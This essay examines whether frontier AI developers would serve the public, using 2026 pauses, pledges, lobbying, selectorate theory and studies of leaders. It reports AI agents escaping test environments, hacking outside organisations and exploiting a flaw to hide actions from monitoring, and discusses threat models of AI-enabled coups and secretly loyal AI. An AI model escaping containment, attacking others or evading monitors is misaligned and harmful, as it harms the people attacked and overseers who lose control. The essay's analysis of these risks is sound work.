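In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, and the stricter security caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

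Rivals did not have to accept the same disadvantages. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration. Outlook Business's *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as saying that the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

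But the decision doesn't meet the condition about scandals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to two developments, the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible cyber capabilities. If OpenAI had carried on as before and its agents had attacked someone else, it could have faced lawsuits and much stricter regulation. Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). That may be true, but a purely selfish company would also have had good reason to pause.

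In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, broke out of their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October.

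The pause was therefore more than symbolic. Outsiders could partly check the results, because the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

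A company's efforts to keep its models from escaping are weak evidence that it cares about the public. Even a company that cared only about itself would want to prevent escapes, since an escaped model could damage its systems or leak its secrets.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. The company lost the sales of a new model while its rivals kept selling theirs. Some customers would have refused to buy it (a bank would not want an agent that touches accounts it was told to leave alone), but others would probably have taken the risk. But OpenAI was under scrutiny after two incidents, so it is hard to know whether it would have made the same decision without that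 scrutiny.

Anthropic and Google had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Nobody outside the company seems to have known about these attacks, though Anthropic disclosed them only nine days after OpenAI admitted to its own. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Disclosure does some damage to a company's reputation but helps others protect themselves, so Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than Google's that a developer would put the public's interests ahead of its own.

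### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

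Anthropic's six-week training delay was substantial for this industry. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's reasoning that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, the delay gave up about as much progress as 12 weeks would have produced at the earlier pace. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

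The delay appears to meet all the conditions. Anthropic lost time, rivals did not have to delay too, and no law or incident forced Anthropic to wait. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The company also kept launching products, including new versions of its top models on 9 November. Evaluators inside the company could perhaps confirm the dates, but they could not show what Anthropic would have done without public pressure. That pressure was considerable. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, and more than 100 people had protested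 outside its headquarters.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, a gain of around $200 billion at its recent valuation. The gain might mean that the delay was never a sacrifice, but it may have had other causes. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

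Anthropic could not have counted on the rise when it made the decision. Its prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that the company later presented the same delay as leadership on safety. But the timing also counts in Anthropic's favour, because it accepted the delay before selling shares, when frightening investors would have cost it the most.

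### Decisions that helped the developer

In 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling more dangerous models, and promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It replaced this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while others went ahead would not help anyone.

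He might be right. In the race models, even a player devoted to the public may accelerate once its rival has, so the change does not prove that Anthropic cares mainly about money. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it could have foreseen this problem. It kept the pledge while dangerous models were years away and the pledge required almost no sacrifice, then removed it when keeping it might have required a large one.

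Also in February, Anthropic began to hold Mythos back. The company seems willing to restrain itself when it thinks it should, but less willing to commit to doing so in advance, which is little comfort to people who don't trust its judgement.

Anthropic's decision to seek money from the Gulf is easier to interpret, because Amodei explained it in private. In 2024 the company had reportedly ruled out Saudi investment on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The region had at least $100 billion to invest, and he thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. Qatar's sovereign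 wealth fund invested that September.

Amodei chose to take money from the Gulf, although he clearly saw the conflict and disliked it. He wrote that Anthropic had tried and failed to stop AI companies from competing for this money. He distinguished taking the money from building large data centres in the Gulf, which he still opposed because it would give authoritarian governments control over the technology itself.

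His reason may have been public-spirited, since he believes the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier. But this belief can justify almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially, and a sincere person could use it to accept one compromise after another without ever deciding to put profit first. To show that there are limits to what the belief justifies, Anthropic would have to turn down something it badly needed to stay at the frontier.

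### Promises that depend on other people

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the most demanding promise of any developer. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

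If OpenAI kept this promise and stopped competing, it could hardly pay for its computing commitments. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the other project is safe enough, close enough to building AGI, and ahead of OpenAI. If someone proposed Anthropic as that project, for example, OpenAI could cite the coalition that called Anthropic unsafe.

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. It came closest to helping a rival in this way in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and discussed a merger with Anthropic. No merger followed, and Altman returned within days. The directors did not publicly cite the clause, and the episode had more to do with their distrust of Altman than with how close Anthropic was to AGI.

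Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* also consists mostly of conditional promises. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and after the Hugging Face attack he feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that developers in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators work inside the company.

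Working with evaluators requires a company to give up some secrecy but very little time. According to Tech Trenches, METR's staff examined Anthropic from August to October, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have intellectual property to protect. He still considers the commitment excellent.

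The rest of Amodei's plan depends on what others do. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, and he thinks limits on pace are useful only if they cover the whole industry. But the prospectus also disclosed the delay to Anthropic's next model, so the company was already slowing down a little on its own.

In the November essay, Amodei says he wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, with exceptions for safety work. Amodei also promises that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and its revenue would depend on continuing.

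Altman and Brockman made a promise of their own on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting the gap in ability between superintelligence and humans. OpenAI writes that it would give up on superintelligence altogether if the alternative were losing control, and it asks other developers to declare the same preference. Tech Trenches points out that the statement contains no threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so it would be hard to tell if OpenAI broke its promise.

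Conditional promises can be reasonable. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety goals. In one of the race models, a single company's restraint achieved only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. But an insincere company would make the same promises, because they don't require it to do anything until everyone else agrees. A better sign of sincerity is whether the company tries to bring about that agreement.

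### Lobbying for or against common rules

When a company says it would be more careful if its rivals had to be, its lobbying is a useful test of that claim, because a law is the obvious way to bind everyone. The company cannot cite competition as a reason to oppose a law that covers both it and its rivals. It could still have honest objections, for example that the law is badly written or exempts foreign companies.

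In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for a weaker version and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

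The industry then began to spend heavily on elections. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes state regulation of AI. Meta set up its own groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. These sums are more informative than statements because the spending is voluntary.

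Anthropic's position is less clear than this suggests. According to Tech Trenches, a draft federal bill that the company had been promoting in Congress became public in October 2026. Under its terms, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would cancel parts of SB 53, and an Anthropic employee soon promised to change the wording.

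Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Tech Trenches trusts the draft more than the essay because Anthropic wrote the draft for congressional staff, not the public. It is fair to be suspicious of the essay for that reason, but Anthropic may have asked in the draft for what it thought Congress would pass. The essay names no bill or sponsor for the proposed limit on speed, so it is too early to know how hard Anthropic will push for it.

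A developer can also support regulation out of self-interest. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government tests and long waits, while a smaller one trying to catch up cannot. Smaller companies would be exempt until they came close to the frontier, but that is when they would start to threaten Anthropic.

### Why AGI could change their behaviour

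All these decisions involved moderate stakes. Developers gave up a few weeks of training, some features or a model's early sales, and their businesses kept growing. A company willing to make these sacrifices might still refuse to give up control of AGI, the world's most valuable technology.

Today's companies also need the approval of the people they want to hire. Amodei says Anthropic asks new employees who turned down other companies to tell those companies which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that the companies then take more interest in those practices. Competing for talented people gives even a selfish company a reason to be careful, but the company would no longer need those people if AGI could do the research.

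Competition could also weaken developers' restraint before anyone builds AGI. Kreps, quoted by Boston 25 News, says leading American models have become much less likely to answer dangerous questions. She asks whether their developers will rethink this as they compete with Chinese models that answer almost anything.

Most of the cases are also about preventing harm that the developer might have to pay for as well, so they provide little evidence about whether it would share the gains. The best example of sharing comes from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins. By 2022, DeepMind had made more than 200 million predictions available to everyone for free. When it announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it at first withheld the code and did not allow commercial use of its public server, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs used the system to design drugs. DeepMind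 released the code for academic use six months later. It still shared a lot, but less than it had before the technology became more useful for making money.

Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which could be a very large sum. The promise doesn't cover their control of the company's models, so they could fulfill it and still decide alone who may use AGI.

A first developer with a long lead might be more careful than today's companies because it would face less competitive pressure. Google held back its chatbot until a rival released one, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for weakening its pledge to pause. If Anthropic were that developer, its revised policy would give it less justification for not pausing, though it would still decide for itself whether its lead was long enough.

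## Whether institutions matter more than the leader's values

A developer with a long lead would not have to worry much about competitors, but it would still have to deal with courts, voters, investors and its own employees. If these groups could make a selfish leader and a generous one do roughly the same things with AGI, the leader's values would matter little.

The *institutional thesis* is that outcomes vary less with who leads than with whom the leader has to satisfy and who can stop them. It applies only to people who might plausibly lead the first actor to develop AGI, since it would fail for some imaginable leaders who are extremely good or extremely bad. In the following invented example, a leader decides what share of the gains from AGI goes to ordinary citizens.

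| Leader | With a strong legislature | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 60% | 40% |
| Selfish | 50% | 5% |

Adding the legislature raises the citizens' share by 45 percentage points under the selfish leader and by 20 under the generous one. Replacing the selfish leader with the generous one raises it by 35 points without the legislature, but by only 10 with it. On average, the legislature matters more than the leader's values in this example, but those values still matter a lot when nobody can overrule the leader.

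### Ambition against ambition

James Madison gave the classic argument for relying on institutions in *Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution. To keep any branch of government from gradually taking over the powers of the others, he wanted to give the officials in each branch both the legal means and the "personal motives" to resist. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who enjoys power will then defend the Senate against the president, even if he cares little about liberty.

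Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". He did not think all politicians were wicked, but a constitution has to work no matter who wins office.

An official needs both the means and the motive to stop an AI company. An outside evaluator who is worried about the company but can only write reports lacks the means, and a regulator who could shut it down has little motive to do so if they hope to work there next year. Madison added that the defence must be proportionate to the danger of attack. A committee with six staff might be able to supervise an ordinary software company, but probably not one that can run millions of artificial lawyers and strategists.

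### Why a leader with few supporters shares less

Madison was mainly concerned with who can stop a leader. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow and colleagues (2002) study whom a leader has to satisfy. They expanded this account, called selectorate theory, in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*.

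The *selectorate* is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group of these people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition might be about half of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few generals and senior officials.

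A leader can win support with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to chosen people, or with public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone. As she needs more supporters, each gets less from a fixed budget for private goods, but a public good remains worth just as much to each.

Suppose a leader has $10 million a year to spend. She can divide it among her supporters or use it to run a free medical AI, which would be worth $2,000 a year to each of the country's 100,000 people.

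| Size of winning coalition | Private payment to each supporter | Value of the medical AI to each supporter | What the supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | The payment |
| 5,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Either |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | The medical AI |

A leader who needs ten supporters pays them instead of providing the country with a service worth $200 million. She would provide the service if she needed 10,000 supporters, even if she cared no more about her citizens than before.

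The size of the selectorate matters too, because a larger one makes the leader's supporters more loyal. Suppose the leader needs ten supporters, and a challenger offers one of them $1 million to switch sides. Once in power, the challenger will choose the ten people he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. The defector has a 50% chance of being among them if the selectorate has 20 members, but only a 1% chance if it has 1,000.

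In a simplified version of the model with only private goods, the smallest yearly payment that keeps a supporter loyal is

*g* = (1 − *δ*)*m* / (1 − *δW*/*S*).

Here *m* is the challenger's offer, *W* is the size of the winning coalition, *S* is the size of the selectorate, and *δ* is how much a payment next year is worth compared with the same payment now. If *δ* is 0.9, the leader has to pay each supporter about $182,000 a year when the selectorate has 20 members, but about $101,000 when it has 1,000. In the larger selectorate, she pays her ten supporters about $1 million in total and keeps almost $9 million.

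She can spend that $9 million on palaces or on the medical AI. Selectorate theory assumes that all leaders want to stay in office, because they need power to achieve anything else, but it leaves them free to choose how to spend the money they don't need for that. A leader who has to spend nearly everything to stay in office has little left for her own goals. So even according to the theory, a leader's values should matter most when she needs only a few supporters and can easily replace them.

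The theory also applies to companies. Growth Lab's recorded talk *#DevTalks* treats shareholders as part of a company's selectorate because they can vote. A higher share price benefits all of them, so it is a public good within the company, even if it benefits no one else.

AGI might also be easier to withhold than most public goods. A government cannot give clean air only to the people who voted for it, but a developer can switch each user's access on or off. A president who needed the votes of 51% of the population could give the best AI to that 51%.

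### Whether the evidence supports the theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* tested the theory on data from many countries and reported that larger winning coalitions were associated with faster growth, better health and more civil liberties. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the book's statistics were flawed.

Democracies tend to have large winning coalitions, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size or some other feature of democracy is responsible for a good result. The book tries to separate the two by removing from its measure of democracy everything that coalition size could predict. This gives coalition size the credit for everything the two have in common, exactly as leaving democracy out would have.

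When Clarke and Stone used the full measure of democracy, 33 of the 70 results lost their statistical significance or reversed. The book had claimed, for example, that people in countries with the largest coalitions live almost 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest, which is more than four times the corrected figure. Larger coalitions had also seemed to raise government spending, but in the corrected results they lowered it. Clarke and Stone acknowledge that the theory may be right and the data too crude to test it, since the book sorted coalitions into only five sizes.

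Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), who developed the theory, replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the statistical criticism but presented new tests and maintained that coalition size does predict what governments provide.

Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems because the places share a national government. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and electricity. This fits the theory if road construction is a private good, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume. That assumption is debatable because anyone can use a road, though the building contracts may go to the leader's friends.

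The theory may also not describe dictatorships well. Gallagher and Hanson's *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) questions whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in countries without working rules for succeeding a leader. The same doubt could apply to the first actor if AGI made that actor's existing rules irrelevant.

Elections, courts and legislatures are institutions too, so the institutional thesis doesn't depend on coalition size. But Clarke and Stone note that some scholars think democracy works because of how citizens think and behave. If those scholars are right, an AI company could copy a democracy's rules into its charter without getting the benefits.

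### What happens when a leader dies

Comparing countries before and after a change of leader can't by itself show whether leaders matter, because the economy also affects who leads. American voters, for instance, are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom. Jones and Olken (2005) solved this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy.

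Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, 77 died naturally or in accidents, and the researchers could use 57 of those deaths to estimate an effect on growth. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

Growth did not rise or fall on average, because good leaders die as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more than usual in either direction. It did, though one of their two main tests was only borderline (*p* = 0.057, against 0.017 for the other). They found no effect when they pretended each leader had died five or six years earlier. They estimate that a leader better than about five-sixths of all leaders adds at least 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, compared with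 an average one. Over ten years, this would make a country about 16% richer.

The results were very different for autocracies and democracies.

| Group | Deaths | Effect on yearly growth of a leader better than about five-sixths of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Autocrats | 29 | 2.1 percentage points |
| Democrats | 22 | None detected |

Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect in the nine cases without political parties and no detectable effect in the 15 with them. The effect was also much stronger where there was no legislature. The most familiar example is China, where the economy grew 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after he died in 1976.

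This is good evidence that leaders matter more when fewer people can stop them, but the groups are small. With only 22 deaths, the study could have missed a modest effect in democracies, and some tests that used other definitions of democracy did find one. A death may also change less in a democracy because the successor often comes from the same party. Leaders would then look unimportant even if a very different successor would have changed a lot.

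Leaders also affect more than growth. The study does not show who got the extra income, and a country can grow quickly while its government oppresses people. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that the study might have missed a change. Both limitations matter for AGI because the main worry about the first developer is how it would treat people, not whether it would make its country richer.

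Constraints limit good leaders as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken suggest that democracy might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe, but might also have prevented Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. Someone who was sure that a benevolent person would control AGI might therefore want fewer constraints. Since nobody can be sure of that, the case for constraints depends on how much harm a bad leader would do compared with how much good a good one would do. If a bad leader could do permanent harm and constraints would only slow a good leader down, constraints are worth having.

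### Whether chief executives matter

A company will probably develop AGI first, so evidence about chief executives could be more relevant than evidence about presidents. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives who moved from one large American company to another. They found that the executives tended to keep their habits, such as how much they borrowed or how often they bought other companies.

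This is weaker evidence than it seems that it matters who runs a company, because a board may choose an executive to carry out a change it has already decided on. For example, a board that wants to buy other companies may hire someone known for doing so, and the company's behaviour then changes when the new executive arrives.

In *Managers with and without Style*, C. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) studied companies whose chief executives left for reasons that had little to do with the company's plans, such as death, illness or normal retirement. Company policies did not change more than usual after these departures, but they did after others, when the board was more likely to have wanted a new direction.

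This resembles what Jones and Olken found for democracies. If a board can choose and dismiss the chief executive, the executive's personal style may matter less than it appears. But the finding might not apply to a founder who controls most of the votes and so is more like an autocrat without a party. The finding also concerns ordinary business decisions such as borrowing and investment. No company in these studies had to decide what to do with a technology that could make it more powerful than its government.

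### When a leader no longer needs people

Institutions can constrain a leader only if someone carries out their decisions. A court has no army, so a president who ignores its rulings is constrained mainly by the risk that officials and soldiers will stop obeying him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this constraint.

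Amodei has the same fear about soldiers and officials, and Forethought extends it to the workers even dictators depend on. If AI systems could do all these people's jobs and were loyal to one person, that person would need hardly anyone's consent. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would shrink towards zero. The leader in the earlier example could keep the entire $10 million without paying even ten supporters.

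Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make it easier for a small group to take power. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could openly obey a single leader. AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone who influenced how they were made. Finally, a few people could have much better AI than everyone else and use it to outwit or overpower their opponents. Heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI projects are best placed to do any of this.

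All three would require AI far more capable than today's, and the first two also depend on governments and armies using it widely. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, because many people will want the systems to follow the law. But a president can legally give many orders, and it can be hard to specify when a system should refuse one. A war or other emergency could also persuade people to accept new systems before anyone had tested them properly.

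Human soldiers and officials can each decide whether to obey, which makes them hard to control. Suppose a president gives an illegal order to 100 officers, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them obey is only about 1 in 38,000. If 100 copies of one AI system replaced the officers, and the copies all made the same decision with the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey would be 90%. Real officers influence one another, so the actual difference would be smaller, but replacing many people who can refuse separately with copies of one system would still be dangerous.

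By the same reasoning, AI could make a constraint stronger. If the system were 99.9% certain to refuse to help with a coup, it would be almost impossible to use for one, and nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. Whether AI weakens the constraint therefore depends on who decides what the system refuses to do and whether the leader can change that later.

Losing workers' cooperation might also matter less to a government that had AGI. A leader who fears a revolution can suppress freedom of assembly and information, which help people organise, or provide more public goods to keep people happy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that the choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. If governments came to rely on income from AI instead of taxes on wages, as Drago and Laine fear, repression would cost them less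 revenue.

People who can refuse a leader now might later lose that power. In ordinary selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because a challenger might leave them out of his coalition. With AI, the leader they already support could stop needing them and replace them all. A general who understood this would have a selfish reason to oppose a coup, even if the leader promised him a fortune, but he would have to act before AI replaced his soldiers.

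### Restoring the need for consent

Forethought's proposed safeguards would mostly make a leader need other people's consent again. It proposes that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. No single person should control enough military AI to stage one, and armies should buy their AI systems from several independent developers. AI companies should check their models for secret loyalties and have security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with them.

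Forethought also wants developers to share information about their best models with employees, outside auditors and legislators from all the major parties. It wants several of these groups to have access to the models themselves, so that the president or chief executive is not the only one with expert advice from AI. This is close to Madison's idea, because it gives people who would lose from a coup the means to prevent it.

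These measures could conflict with attempts to make the race safer. Wider access to dangerous capabilities makes misuse by outsiders more likely, so Forethought recommends sharing some of them only with trusted groups. It also opposes merging AI development into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. However, having fewer competitors could make an accident less likely, as in Gan's race model.

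A powerful leader could also remove many of the safeguards, as Forethought admits. The safeguards might still help, because removing some of them would require other people's agreement. For example, a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself, though it can pressure the company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Some leaders might also seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so making a coup harder could deter them.

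### Leaders who choose their own limits

Even if institutions shape what leaders do, leaders may also shape the institutions, so the values of whoever is in charge when the rules are written could matter for a long time. According to selectorate theory, a leader is better off with a small winning coalition and a large selectorate, because supporters then stay loyal for little reward. A selfish leader who could change the institutions would therefore move them in that direction.

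George Washington could probably have remained president until he died, but he retired after two terms. Later presidents treated this as a rule until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, and a constitutional amendment made it law in 1951. His restraint limited his successors for more than a century, including some who wanted to stay longer.

Mozambique, one of the cases in Jones and Olken's study, is another example. Its president, Samora Machel, died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, made peace with the country's rebels and introduced free markets and multi-party democracy. The economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Jones and Olken count this as an effect of changing the leader, but part of what Chissano did was change the institutions.

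The first developer's leaders might have to make similar choices within a few weeks, including whom their AGI obeys, when it can refuse an order and who can change these rules. Americans have corrected bad decisions by amending their constitution, but if AGI also made lock-in possible, later generations might be unable to correct the leaders' mistakes.

But founders are not completely free. The framers of the American constitution needed nine states to approve it, so they had to compromise. The leaders of an AI company will likewise have to compromise if they write the rules while they still need employees, investors and a government's permission, which is a good reason to write them early. Forethought adds that everyone has an interest in preventing a coup while nobody knows who could stage one. A chief executive who thinks a rival has a good chance of winning should want strict limits on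 the winner.

### Institutions that react too slowly

Even well-designed institutions may be too slow. The appeals court in Washington ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic almost seven months after Hegseth announced it. If AI research were going ten times as fast, seven months would bring nearly six years of progress at today's pace. By then, the first developer could have become too powerful for the court's decision to matter.

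Slow punishment can still deter people. A chief executive who expects to go to prison two years after breaking the law has a reason to obey it now. But he loses that reason if he expects AGI to leave the courts unable to imprison him by then.

One remedy is to require permission in advance. If a company needs approval from several independent groups before it can use a powerful model, a slow decision delays the company instead of letting it do as it likes. Requiring approval would also delay useful things such as new medicines, and a foreign rival might not have to wait. The requirement is most attractive if the danger is large and the company is far ahead of its rivals. A government that thinks a rival is two months behind might find it intolerable.

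### People the leader doesn't have to satisfy

Institutions that make a leader serve more people do not necessarily make her serve everyone. In *Federalist 51*, Madison warned that within a single country, "the rights of the minority will be insecure" if a common interest unites the majority. Part of his answer was to have so many different groups in society that a majority would rarely agree to oppress anyone.

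That answer is less helpful to people abroad. Suppose the leader with $10 million could use it to help her country's companies drive foreign competitors out of business. This would be worth $3,000 to each citizen and cost foreigners much more. If she needs 10,000 supporters, they will prefer this to the medical AI, which is worth $2,000 to each of them. The decision would be the same if the winning coalition included the whole country, because none of the victims would belong to it.

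The institutional thesis has a serious limitation as an answer to whether the first developer would serve the public. Public benefit, in the narrow sense, goes to the people a leader does not need to satisfy. Institutions can make some of them insiders by giving them a vote or a share, but the rest depend on luck or someone's goodwill.

People in other countries may sometimes benefit from what a government does for its own voters. If it publishes a cure, they can use it too, and if it prevents its AGI from escaping, everyone is safer. But a developer can easily exclude foreigners from using a model, so they might not share in most of the gains.

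The constraints that prevent a president from robbing her citizens could also prevent her from giving AGI's benefits to foreigners, if voters wanted to keep them. An autocrat would be freer to be generous, but also freer to conquer his neighbours. In a democracy, outsiders depend more on voters' values, so values could matter a great deal even if the leader's own mattered very little.

### When each side is right

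The case that institutions matter more than the leader's values is strongest while the first developer still depends on people who can refuse to help it. Today's AI companies need researchers who could work elsewhere, investors who could sell their shares and suppliers who could withhold chips. A chief executive who openly tried to take over a country would probably lose all of them.

Even now, the constraints on AI companies leave room for their leaders' values to matter. American AI companies face similar laws and markets, yet Anthropic and OpenAI's president have funded opposite sides over AI regulation. Different business interests may explain some of this, but the leaders' beliefs probably played a part too.

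The leader's values will matter more than institutions when someone decides whom AGI obeys, especially if the decision is quick and secret and needs no outside approval. After that, if AGI obeyed one person and could replace everyone else, the outcome would depend on what that person wanted. If AGI followed the law and no one could change it without the agreement of several independent groups, even a selfish leader might have less freedom to abuse power than leaders do now. People outside the first developer's country would still need something to bargain with, or voters and leaders there who cared about them.

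## Legal structures meant to bind the first developer

A company can write limits on its leaders into its legal structure before it has AGI, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to do. Each names a public purpose in its charter, the document that sets out a company's basic rules, and each has given a separate body the right to choose most or all of its directors. Such a structure can protect a leader who wants to give up profit for the public much more easily than it can force an unwilling leader to do so.

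### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Delaware law, which governs both companies, has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Their directors have to consider the shareholders' returns, the public purpose in the charter, and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Willison (2026) quotes two versions of Anthropic's purpose. In 2021 the company promised to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and it later changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. Both are broad enough to justify releasing a model because people would find it useful, or withholding it because it might be dangerous.

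Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors should give each interest. A board could give up $1 billion to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident, or it could accept that risk to earn the money. A judge would probably accept either choice if the directors had informed themselves, had no personal interest in the decision, and chose something that a person of sound judgement might approve.

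Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. In a private company, they must hold at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would have cost $30 billion. The company's listing in November 2026 made it much easier to bring a case, though not to win one. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November, at which about 22,500 shares were enough.

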